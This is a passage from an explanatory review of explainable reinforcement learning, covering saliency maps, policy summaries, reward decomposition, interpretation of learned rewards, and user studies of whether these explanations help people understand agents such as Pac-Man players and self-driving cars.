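The argmax rule gives all of $R_k$ to the neuron with the largest contribution. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 4 might receive input from two neurons, one that responds to the pedestrian and one that responds to a parked van:

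| Input neuron | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Relevance, $z^+$ rule | Relevance, argmax rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Parked van | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The argmax rule produces a simpler map, but it would assign the van no saliency even if the van contributed 5.9. Both rules also leave out evidence against the action, such as a truck following too closely for the car to brake safely.

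Huber and colleagues used the argmax rule only between the network's convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small areas of the screen. They used the $z^+$ rule for the later layers, which combine these patterns into Q-values. They also used it for the last step down to the pixels, where the argmax rule would have highlighted only a few scattered points. On one Pac-Man screen, the $z^+$ rule alone highlighted nearly every object, while the combined method highlighted mainly the area around Pac-Man.

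The researchers checked whether the maps depended on what the network had learned by replacing its weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The maps changed, but they did not reflect the last layers well enough to distinguish between actions. For example, a map explaining why a car braked could look much like one explaining why it accelerated.

### Three Pac-Man agents with different rewards

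Huber and colleagues trained three agents to play the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. One received the game's usual points as its reward, and another was rewarded only for eating power pellets. The third received the usual points but lost 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

The researchers divided 133 people into four groups. Two groups saw randomly chosen scenes, and two saw scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, shown as green highlighting on the video. Each summary had five clips, and the videos hid the score. Participants first played the game and had to pass quizzes on the rules and the videos. The saliency groups also had to pass a quiz on the maps.

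For each agent, participants described its strategy and chose up to three of six objects as the most important to it. They gained a point for each object connected to the agent's goal or to the information it used, and lost up to a point for each wrong one. They then chose the better player from each pair of agents, as in Amir and Amir's experiments.

| Scenes | Saliency maps | Correct agent choices (out of 3) | Object score |
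|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| Random | yes | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | no | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | yes | 2.13 | 2.55 |

Guessing would give 1.5 correct choices on average, so people who saw random scenes without maps did little better than chance. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV scenes without maps did significantly better at choosing agents ($p = 0.014$) and identifying objects ($p = 0.008$). Among people who saw maps, the choice of scenes significantly affected only the object score.

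Saliency maps did not significantly improve either result. With random scenes, the object score was lower with maps than without. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped, which gave $p = 0.965$. Testing whether they hurt would have given $p \approx 0.04$ on the same data. With so many comparisons, the lower score could be due to chance, but it does not support adding maps to random scenes.

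The maps may have helped people who saw random scenes choose between agents ($p = 0.062$). They may also have helped people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV scenes describe the agents' strategies. The average score for these descriptions rose from 1.50 to 2.13 ($p = 0.088$). Both tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would have roughly doubled the p-values.

The better descriptions came mainly from people who wrote that the agent focused on the area around Pac-Man. The researchers counted this as correct for all three agents, so someone could gain three points by reporting where the saliency maps were green, without noticing any difference between the agents. The choice of scenes did more than the saliency maps to help people identify what each agent pursued, such as power pellets.

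Earlier studies had also found little benefit. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behavior equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) found that saliency maps improved people's descriptions of an agent with only marginal significance ($p = 0.086$). The improvement was significant with reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into a part for each type of reward.

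Greydanus and colleagues had been more positive, reporting that their maps helped non-experts reason about Atari agents. But their study asked people to identify overfit agents, which had learned to rely on clues that would not help them elsewhere. Maps suit this task because they may highlight something that has nothing to do with playing well.

### Why the maps helped so little

Most participants in the Pac-Man study seem to have ignored the maps. When people in the saliency groups explained which objects they had picked, fewer than a third of their answers mentioned the green highlighting. They mentioned it even less often when comparing agents.

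The highlighting may have been hard to follow in a moving video. The agent chose a new action every four frames, so at 30 frames per second it made more than seven decisions a second, each with its own map. Huber and colleagues blended successive maps to reduce flickering and let people pause the video, but one participant still found the green area hard to see. However, the 2019 study used still images and also found only a marginal benefit, so motion is probably not the only problem.

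People also had trouble interpreting the maps. Widely scattered highlighting meant that the agent had not yet learned what mattered, but some people in pilot studies thought it was a good sign because the agent seemed to be considering more information. In the main study, people who had taken an AI course or done AI research chose agents better with maps (2.25 correct with random scenes and 2.5 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV) than the whole group did, but each average comes from only four people. If experts do benefit more, raw saliency maps may be more useful to developers looking for faults than to drivers.

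Even someone who reads a saliency map correctly learns only where the influential pixels are, not how they affect the decision. A driver who sees a pedestrian highlighted can't tell from that whether the car will stop or speed up to get past first. The Pac-Man agents had different goals, but all of them relied mostly on the area around Pac-Man. Huber and colleagues suggest that maps might be more useful for comparing agents that differ in ways other than their goals.

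Saliency maps based on Q-values can also highlight features that don't affect the agent's choice, because Q-values combine how good the situation is with how much better one action is than another. For example, a map could highlight an empty road that raises the Q-values of all of a car's actions equally.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested five methods that alter the image, as blurring does. For 1,000 states from each of four games, they covered the whole screen, uncovered the pixels each method rated most relevant first, and measured how quickly the agent's values recovered. The method that best identified what made a state valuable was not the best at identifying what favored the chosen action.

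The results also depended on whether the researchers covered the screen with black or with random noise. In two games, randomly generated maps beat all five methods on one test, until the researchers changed how two of the methods altered the image. The benchmark did not include LRP, but it shows that a convincing map may be a poor guide to what the agent relies on.

Huber and colleagues propose that future systems show the summary first and add saliency maps only when a viewer asks for them, with text to help interpret the maps.

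### Testing what a map seems to show

Researchers can misread saliency maps too. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game and computing new maps. The first concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and a map may highlight it, which suggests that the agent is aiming there. If the agent aims at tunnels in general, the highlighting should move with the tunnel. But the highlighting weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. The agent may still have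 learned to aim at tunnels in one part of the wall, but readers can't tell this from a general strategy by looking at a single map.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent then collected less reward, usually because it died early. The size of the loss varied with the type of change, but the maps highlighted the score almost equally each time. The maps correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, but they didn't show how much a wrong score would harm its play.

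The third test found no consistent relationship over 1,000 frames between how close enemies in Amidar were to the player and how strongly they were highlighted, although closer enemies had seemed to be highlighted more strongly. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on the highlighting.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them. They also argue that blurring or covering pixels creates images the game would never produce, so the network's output may not show what it would do if an object were absent. LRP avoids this problem because it doesn't alter the image, but Atrey and colleagues did not test LRP.

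Huber, Limmer and André reply that Atrey and colleagues relied on manual inspection of the maps both to form and to check their hypotheses. This is only partly fair, since Atrey and colleagues did measure the average saliency around each object. Atrey and colleagues also studied only two games and one learning algorithm, which is a more serious limitation.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to the criticism in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by combining saliency maps with tests of behavior. They trained Breakout agents with four learning algorithms and used LRP to measure how much relevance fell on each kind of object. The bricks received about 60% of the relevance for two of the algorithms and about 20% for the other two. When the researchers changed the color of the bricks, agents trained with the first two algorithms lost almost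 all their reward at some points in training, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the color of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained agents on a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. The maps still marked this ball as somewhat relevant, and in later tests the agents sometimes went for it. The maps had therefore revealed a useless habit that people could confirm by watching the agents play.

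This is better evidence for saliency maps than the user studies provide, but it concerns the maps' accuracy about the agent rather than people's understanding of them. Beylier and colleagues did not repeat the tunnel or Amidar tests, and their method requires someone to label the objects in advance. It may also miss relationships between objects, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) presents a new saliency method and describes plans to compare maps of driving scenes against marked hazards, but it does not yet include a human evaluation.

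A developer can test a suspicious saliency map more easily than a driver can interpret it. If the map highlights the red light but not the pedestrian, the developer can run the same scene in a simulator with a green light. A clip of what the car does in that simulation would show the driver more than the map does.

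## Explaining what the agent is rewarded for

When a self-driving car pulls out from behind a slow truck, a saliency map might highlight the truck, but it wouldn't show whether the car pulled out to save time or to get away from a badly secured load. Knowing the reason would help the driver predict what the car will do behind a slow truck with nothing to fall off. To work out the reason, she needs to know what reward the car expects from each action.

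People easily confuse the training reward, a reward model and the agent's actual objective. The training reward is the number the agent receives at each step while it learns. Developers often write a formula for it. If the task is too complicated for that, they may instead use ratings from a reward model, a program that learns from people's demonstrations or choices how to rate behavior. The actual objective is what the trained agent pursues, which can differ from what the developers rewarded. In goal misgeneralization, for example, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

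A reward model can differ from what people want. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A reward model trained on her driving might learn to reward braking when the light is on, although the light has nothing to do with why she brakes. A car trained on this reward would probably be unsafe.

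Even a correct list of rewards can give the wrong idea of what an agent will do. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues trained a Pac-Man agent that received 1 point for a regular pellet, 5 for a power pellet and at least 20 for a ghost. The agent focused on regular pellets because the maze contains so many of them, but someone who read only the list of rewards might expect it to hunt ghosts.

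### Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

A Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't show what kinds of reward the agent expects. Reward decomposition splits it into a part for each kind. Earlier researchers had used this technique to speed up learning, and Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed using it to explain decisions. Developers first divide the reward into types $c$, such as time, safety and fuel. The Q-value then divides in the same way:

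$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent learns a separate Q-function $Q_c$ for each reward type $c$ and takes the action with the highest total Q-value. A bar chart can show how much each reward type contributes to each action's total.

Suppose two cars are behind the truck with the loose load. Their developers weighted time and safety differently.

| Car | Action | Time | Safety | Fuel | Q-value |
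|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | pass | 10 | −4 | −1 | 5 |
| Hurried | stay behind | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cautious | pass | 7 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| Cautious | stay behind | 6 | −4 | 0 | 2 |

Both cars pass the truck, and the state has an importance of 3 for both, so HIGHLIGHTS would treat them alike and the clips would look the same. The reasons appear when one subtracts the parts for staying from the parts for passing:

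$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s, \text{pass}) - Q_c(s, \text{stay})$$

For the hurried car, the differences are +6 for time, −2 for safety and −1 for fuel. For the cautious car, they are +1, +3 and −1. If the load were secure and staying behind the truck carried no risk, the Q-value of staying would rise to 4 for the hurried car and 6 for the cautious one. The hurried car would still pass, but the cautious car would stay.

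A full chart is hard to read when there are many reward types, and the training reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The hurried car's disadvantages add up to 3, and the time it saves is enough to outweigh them. The cautious car's only disadvantage is 1 point of fuel, which safety outweighs, so the explanation can leave out its small saving of time. The method also lists the fewest disadvantages needed to show why every listed advantage is necessary. These would be safety for the hurried car and fuel for the cautious one.

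The researchers tested this on the spacecraft-landing task LunarLander, splitting the reward into eight types. Four were shaping rewards, extra rewards that guide learning, for example by penalizing high speed. The agent learned to land safely, but the shaping rewards determined almost all of its decisions. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have been the main concern, speed and distance to the pad mattered most. A developer would want to know this because shaping rewards are only a means to a safe landing. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to another broad class of learning algorithms, also to help developers find out why training goes wrong.

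Reward decomposition explains one decision at a time, and Saulières classifies it as a method for explaining actions. Someone still has to choose which decisions to show, so researchers have combined reward decomposition with policy summaries.

### When the bars are wrong

Septon, Huber and colleagues argue that reward decomposition represents the agent's decision-making faithfully because the agent learns a value for each part of the reward during training, whereas saliency maps come from a separate analysis afterwards. The decomposition is faithful in the sense that the agent adds up these values to choose its action, but each value is a prediction of future reward and can be wrong.

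How wrong it is depends partly on the learning algorithm. To update a Q-value, an algorithm has to assume what the agent will do next. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three algorithms that make different assumptions:

| Algorithm | Assumed next action | What a bar predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | best for that reward type alone | reward if the agent pursued only that type |
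| Decomposed SARSA | one chosen as in training, sometimes at random | reward if the agent kept exploring |
| Decomposed Q-learning | best for the total | reward under the agent's own policy |

HRA would calculate the hurried car's time bar as if the car will take every later chance to save time, and its safety bar as if the car will drive as safely as possible. The car can't do both, so the total is usually too high.

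This caused a failure in a small gridworld with treasure, gold, cliffs and a monster. The HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and only had to move up to collect it. Instead, it repeatedly moved right into a wall until the episode ended. The bars showed that the agent expected about the same reward from the treasure whichever way it moved, but it also expected gold from every move except up, because moving up would end the episode. The treasure estimate was calculated as if the agent would go to the treasure next, and the gold estimate as if it would go for the gold. After each bump into the wall, the same calculation led the agent to move right again.

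SARSA can produce a different error. During training, agents sometimes act at random to find out what happens. Suppose a car does this 10% of the time beside a wall, and one of its four actions steers into the wall, which carries a penalty of 40. Its chance of hitting the wall within ten steps is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22%, so without discounting, its safety bar would show a loss of about 9 points. After training, the car stops acting at random and never hits the wall, but the bar still shows the loss.

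Decomposed Q-learning avoids both problems. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that its parts converge to the correct values for the best policy if the agent stores them in a table and tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof does not cover neural networks, but a network version came very close to the correct values in the gridworld, as did decomposed SARSA. HRA's errors stayed large.

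Developers can detect some errors from the signs of the bars. In LunarLander, HRA predicted large positive totals for reward types that could only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. The researchers traced this to the program that adjusted the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. In a simulator, a developer can also run the agent many times from the same state, add up the reward of each type in each run, and compare the averages with the bars.

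Even accurate bars leave out whatever the training reward leaves out. If the developers gave the car no penalty for splashing pedestrians, no bar will show that the car ignores them. The labels can also mislead, since a bar marked "safety" may cover only collisions.

Septon, Huber and colleagues trained their own agents with HRA and checked that splitting the reward did not make their highway agent perform worse. But as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, an HRA agent can perform well even when its parts wrongly estimate the reward its policy will earn. People can use the bars in Septon, Huber and colleagues' study to see which kinds of reward drove a decision, but the bars are not a reliable forecast of the reward the agent will collect.

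### What people learn from reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Each turn, the agent had to attack one of four parts of a map. It earned points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends.

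Participants in the study predicted the agent's choice in 14 decisions and saw what it did after each prediction. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars and one saw both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions. People who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither ($p = 0.005$). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over none. The bars had a significant benefit only when the researchers compared everyone who had seen them, with or without maps, to everyone who hadn't ($p = 0.012$).

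Some people learned about the agent's mistakes from the bars. The agent had been trained with decomposed SARSA, so its value estimates included heavy penalties for damaging friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. One wrote that the agent seemed afraid of a map with four friendly forts. They understood the agent's values correctly, although it never attacked a friend when it had another option.

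Predictions did not improve over the 14 decisions. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. On three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. Some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while people without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations also had 63% of the cases in which someone ran out of time. The study is therefore evidence that reward bars help people describe an agent, but not that they help people predict its actions.

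Septon, Huber and colleagues combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS. After excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, they had 127 participants for a highway task and 159 for Pac-Man. In each task, each participant saw states chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. For each pair of reward types, such as driving fast and keeping to the right lane, participants judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.

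| Comparison | Highway | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Reward bars against no bars | better with bars | better with bars |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random states, no bars | no significant difference | better with HIGHLIGHTS |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random states, with bars | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The benefit of the bars was clearer in Pac-Man ($p < 0.001$ for every comparison) than in the highway task ($p$ between 0.014 and 0.018). In both tasks, people who saw bars for random states did better than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips without bars. The researchers suggest that the choice of states mattered less once people had the information they needed from the bars.

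The two kinds of explanation also differed in format. People without bars saw short videos, while people with bars saw a still image of either the most important moment or a randomly chosen one, because the bars change with every decision. The stills were easier to study but left out what happened before and after, so the study can't separate the effect of the bars from the effect of the format. The missing context may also explain why HIGHLIGHTS did not help the people who saw bars, since an escape from a ghost may look ordinary in a single frame.

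The task also favored the bars, because participants had to compare reward types and the bars showed the size of each one. In Pac-Man, the researchers worked out the correct answers by looking at each agent's Q-values and actions over several games, so the bars and the answer key drew on some of the same numbers. The researchers acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been too well suited to the task.

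They do report some cases in which adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars may have helped. One car received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both bars and HIGHLIGHTS judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people who saw bars with random states. In Pac-Man, one agent valued ghosts only slightly more than regular pellets. 31% of people who saw both recognized that it preferred ghosts, compared with 20% of people who saw bars with random states. But there were three possible answers, so 31% is no better than guessing.

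On the highway, people with bars did better but were no more confident or satisfied, much as HIGHLIGHTS had improved accuracy without improving confidence.

### Adding what would have happened otherwise

Reward bars show the reward an agent expects from an alternative action but not what would happen if the agent took it. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, added scenes that show what would happen. They adapted the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm, which compares two agents, to a single agent. In every state, the program records what would happen if the agent took its second-best action and then followed its policy for a few steps. It shows the states in which this outcome differs most in value from that of the preferred action. The driver would see her car pass the truck on one side of the screen and stay behind it on the other.

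In a study with 90 people, each participant saw reward bars, contrasting scenes or both. In another with 50 people, each participant saw all three kinds of explanation, one for each of three agents. In both studies, people identified the agents' priorities significantly better with both explanations than with either alone. Confidence and satisfaction again did not differ significantly.

The scenes can also expose a false prediction. If the gridworld agent's bars show a predicted gold reward after it bumps into the wall, a clip of the next few steps will show it bumping into the wall again. Neither study tested whether people would notice such a contradiction, because participants only had to rank reward types.

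Explaining trade-offs may also help people judge whether a decision was right. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* explains the choices of programs that calculate a plan from a known model of their task, such as one that weighs a robot's travel time against its energy use. In its user study, the explanations significantly improved people's ability to judge whether the program had made appropriate decisions. However, these programs work from exact costs, which a trained agent has to estimate.

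### Checking a reward learned from people

Suppose in every recorded drive where the car met a dog, someone was walking it, and the driver stopped. A reward model trained on these drives could rate stopping highly because of the person, the dog or both. All three fit the recordings, but they differ when a dog runs into the road alone. A developer could check how much weight the model gives to dogs, and so find out whether it ignores them before any car trains on the reward.

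Michaud and colleagues give two reasons to examine the reward model instead of waiting to see how the trained agent behaves. If the agent does badly, it may be unclear whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. An objective may also be simpler than the behavior that achieves it. For example, a passenger being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns, but she can predict where she will end up.

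Michaud and colleagues describe an early attempt from 2019, in which Russell and Santos fitted decision trees to a reward function and ranked features by how much they affected the reward, both in single states and overall. If the two rankings agreed, Russell and Santos regarded the features as a trustworthy explanation. Michaud and colleagues object that a simplified model may leave out the faults that make a reward unsafe, and they examine the reward model directly instead. Another way to avoid this problem is to make the reward model itself a tree. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) trained such trees on people's choices between trajectories and found evidence that they can help reveal a misaligned reward.

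Michaud and colleagues trained reward models on the correct rewards from recordings of expert play, which should be easier than learning from people's inconsistent judgments. In one gridworld, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a green goal square, which its own figure then covered. Saliency maps suggested that the model looked only at the scene after each move, although it would need the scene before the move to know where the goal had been. The researchers guessed that it had learned to give 1 point whenever it could see no goal. They tested this with scenes that they had made by hand:

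| Scene | Correct reward | Model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | about 1 |
| Agent reaches one of two goals | 1 | about 0 |
| Agent reaches one of many goals | 1 | negative |

The guess was right, but agents trained on the wrong reward performed almost as well in a new gridworld with two goals as agents trained on the correct reward. The researchers point out that the wrong reward would fail badly in a gridworld with an object that removed all the goals, because an agent would learn to seek out that object.

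They found a similar shortcut in Seaquest, an Atari game. The reward model relied mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, so the model had to track the ball. When the researchers hid the score in Seaquest, the model's ratings became much noisier. An agent trained on these ratings still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the correct reward.

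Saliency maps can show that a reward model relies on the wrong features, but not whether this will change an agent's behavior. For example, doubling every reward changes the model's outputs but not the agent's best actions, while swapping the rewards of the two best states may change its behavior completely.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use this fact to simplify a reward before showing it to anyone. They rely on potential shaping, which changes the reward for each step but leaves the best policy the same:

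$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, with zero for states that end the task. The car earns 10 for arriving two steps after it chooses its exit, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If $\Phi$ is 4 on the highway and 6 on the ramp, the new rewards are $0 + 0.9 \times 6 - 4 = 1.4$ and $10 + 0 - 6 = 4$. Their discounted total is $1.4 + 0.9 \times 4 = 5$, which is 4 less than the original 9. Every other route from the same starting point also loses 4, so the exit is still the best choice. But a person would find the original rewards of 0 and 10 easier to understand than 1.4 and 4.

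Jenner and Gleave reverse the process by searching for the $\Phi$ that makes most rewards close to zero, or makes the reward change smoothly over time. When they started with a simple gridworld reward and complicated it, their program recovered something close to the original. Reward models trained on simulated preferences in the gridworlds stayed noisy and hard to read, even after simplification. They think the noise that remained in another task probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, so a confusing picture could be a warning. They judged the pictures themselves and did not test them on users.

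A person without technical training might learn more from examples. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert show an original trajectory beside an altered one and give the reward for each. A driver could see, for example, that stopping for a dog with its owner earns a high rating and that stopping for a dog alone earns almost nothing. The researchers tested such pairs on a computer model standing in for a person and found that they helped it predict rewards for new trajectories, though not perfectly. People may learn less from the pairs than the model did, just as they learned less from the examples chosen for exact learners.

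### How much of the reward to show

Developers who know the reward could tell people what it is. Sanneman and Shah compared this with other kinds of explanation in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When the reward had more features, people understood it less well and found the task more demanding. Giving them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information increased their workload. Grouping related features was the next most effective approach, and it also reduced workload when the reward was complex.

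How well this works depends on the groups. Suppose a car earns the following rewards per minute on four equally common types of road: 1 on highways, 0.8 on main roads, −0.8 on side streets and −1 in alleys. An explanation could combine them in several ways:

| Groups | Complexity (bits) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All roads together | 0 | 0.82 |
| Highways and main roads; side streets and alleys | 1 | 0.01 |
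| Highways and alleys; main roads and side streets | 1 | 0.82 |
| Each type separate | 2 | 0 |

Complexity here measures how much information the groups keep about the type of road. Distortion is the error left after predicting each road's reward from the average of its group. Grouping highways with main roads keeps almost all of the useful information with half the complexity of the full list, while grouping highways with alleys is no better than treating all roads alike.

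Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, had a program find such groups. It maximizes

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

where $X$ is the original feature, $Y$ is the reward and $Z$ is the group. The first term is how much the groups reveal about the reward, the second is their complexity, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the program favors simplicity. The researchers also made deliberately poor groups, so they could vary distortion and complexity separately.

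Fifty-one people saw the groups as colored regions on a 5 × 5 grid of rewards. They ranked features by importance and drew the path they thought would earn the most reward. The researchers excluded six people, mostly for failing attention checks. The more distorted the explanation, the worse people did on both tasks. On a grid of random rewards, the correlation between distortion and performance was −0.83 for rankings and −0.68 for paths. People also found more complex explanations more demanding (a correlation of 0.53). On a grid where rewards fell steadily with distance from one square, the correlation between complexity and workload was weaker and not significant, but it was significant across both grids combined.

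The weaker correlation for paths suggests that knowing which features matter is easier than working out what to do about them. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) also found that agreement between a person and an agent has two separate components, one for the reward's features and weights and one for the behavior the reward leads to. In a second experiment by Sanneman and colleagues, 47 people saw rewards for different colors and planned a route to collect colored samples. Less distorted explanations were again associated with better rankings, but not with significantly better routes. The researchers think the more complicated display may be the reason.

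## Whether summaries let people predict actions and failures

Studies that test whether people "understand" an agent measure at least four different abilities: picking the better of two agents, naming an agent's priorities, predicting its action in a state they haven't seen, and saying where it will fail. For example, a driver may know that her self-driving car puts safety far above speed but not know that it overlooks cyclists at dusk.

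A person who can tell which agent is better and predict most of its actions may still not know when it will fail. Suppose car A crashes on one trip in 1,000, always because it overlooks a cyclist at dusk, and car B crashes on one trip in 100, in all kinds of ordinary traffic. A driver who watches five clips of each will probably notice that A drives better and correctly choose it. She can also predict A's actions in almost every state, because it usually drives sensibly. But unless one of the clips shows a cyclist at dusk, she has no reason to take the wheel when she meets one. Someone who had read only A's crash reports would know when to take over but not which car was better.

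The table groups user studies by the ability they tested.

| Ability | Studies and what people had to do |
|---|---|
| Picking the better agent | Amir and Amir: choose a Pac-Man player; Amitai and Amir: choose a Frogger player; Solomon and colleagues: keep or reject an updated policy |
| Naming its priorities | Huber and colleagues: pick the objects that matter to it; Luss and colleagues: tell a food eater from a ghost hunter; Septon and colleagues: rank its rewards |
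| Predicting its action | Huang, Held and colleagues: pick a car's path in new traffic; Lage and colleagues: predict actions in nine new states; Narayan: trace a robot's path in a new gridworld; Boggess and colleagues: say what a team of robots will do |
| Saying where it will fail | Huang, Bhatia and colleagues: say when they would take control; Menkes and colleagues: pick the scene that needs a takeover; Shefin and colleagues: say whether an agent in a risky state will reach its goal safely |

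Few studies test the last ability, and even those in the bottom row gave participants a lot of help. In both takeover studies, the researchers supplied the scenes, so participants didn't have to think of dangerous situations themselves. Shefin and colleagues showed participants the states with the highest estimated risk, so participants didn't have to work out where the risk was.

### Choosing between an old and a new policy

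In the study by Solomon and colleagues, most participants decided whether to adopt a policy updated from their own corrections. The researchers recruited 308 people online, ran five rounds of updates with each person and analyzed the results of 280. They scored each decision by comparing the two policies' average results on 18 grids.

When an update made the policy worse, people who saw the old and new policies on the grid where they differed most chose the better one 72.7% of the time. People who saw both policies on the grid they had just corrected were right only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and so adopted most of the harmful updates. They judged well whether an update had helped on that grid, but the scene, though accurate, misled them about the other grids.

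At the end, participants chose whether to play for a bonus themselves or let the agent play. Among people who had seen the most revealing grids, those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who didn't ($p = 0.006$). The other groups showed no such difference. This is good evidence that well-chosen scenes can help people decide when to rely on an agent.

However, the test statistics for the main comparison are too large to come from one score per person, so the researchers must have counted each person's choices separately. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, which probably makes the p-values too low. The researchers also asked only whether a policy had become worse, not where.

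### Recognizing an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Pac-Man agents with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from explanations of single moments in the game. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

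| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People's forecasts were clearly better than guessing only for the agent that was trying to lose a life. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it from the minus signs.

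The video did best, which is encouraging for summaries made of clips. But when the agent was trying to get itself killed, only 45% of the answers based on the video were right. Most of the wrong answers were that it was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. If people can't tell that an agent is trying to fail, they will probably find it even harder to notice one that fails by accident in rare situations.

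### Predicting the next action

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, gave people an almost complete description of a policy instead of clips from which they would have to work it out. The description was a decision tree that matched the policy in over 99% of the states in a maze. The tree stayed on screen while participants predicted which of five actions the policy would take.

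Half of the trees were contrastive, meaning they described the policy by how it differed from one people already knew. The familiar policy belonged to a player called Alice, who moved up in one half of the maze and down in the other. Some branches of a contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice" instead of an action.

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions. The rest answered eight questions each.

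| Size of complete tree | Size of contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | 86% | 80% |
| large | small | 84% | 92% |
| small | large | 83% | 72% |
| large | large | 90% | 80% |

None of these differences was significant. People answered significantly faster with the complete tree when it was the smaller one or when both trees were large. The contrastive tree was never significantly better in accuracy, speed or perceived difficulty, even when it was much smaller. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping the familiar policy in mind may take extra effort. Contrasts helped people compare two agents in Amitai and Amir's study, but here they didn't help people predict what a single agent would do.

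The accuracy is also a reason for caution about other kinds of summary, because these participants got between 8% and 28% of the answers wrong even though they had passed a test and had nearly the whole policy in front of them. However, the policies were randomly generated rules, and a trained agent with a sensible purpose might be easier to predict.

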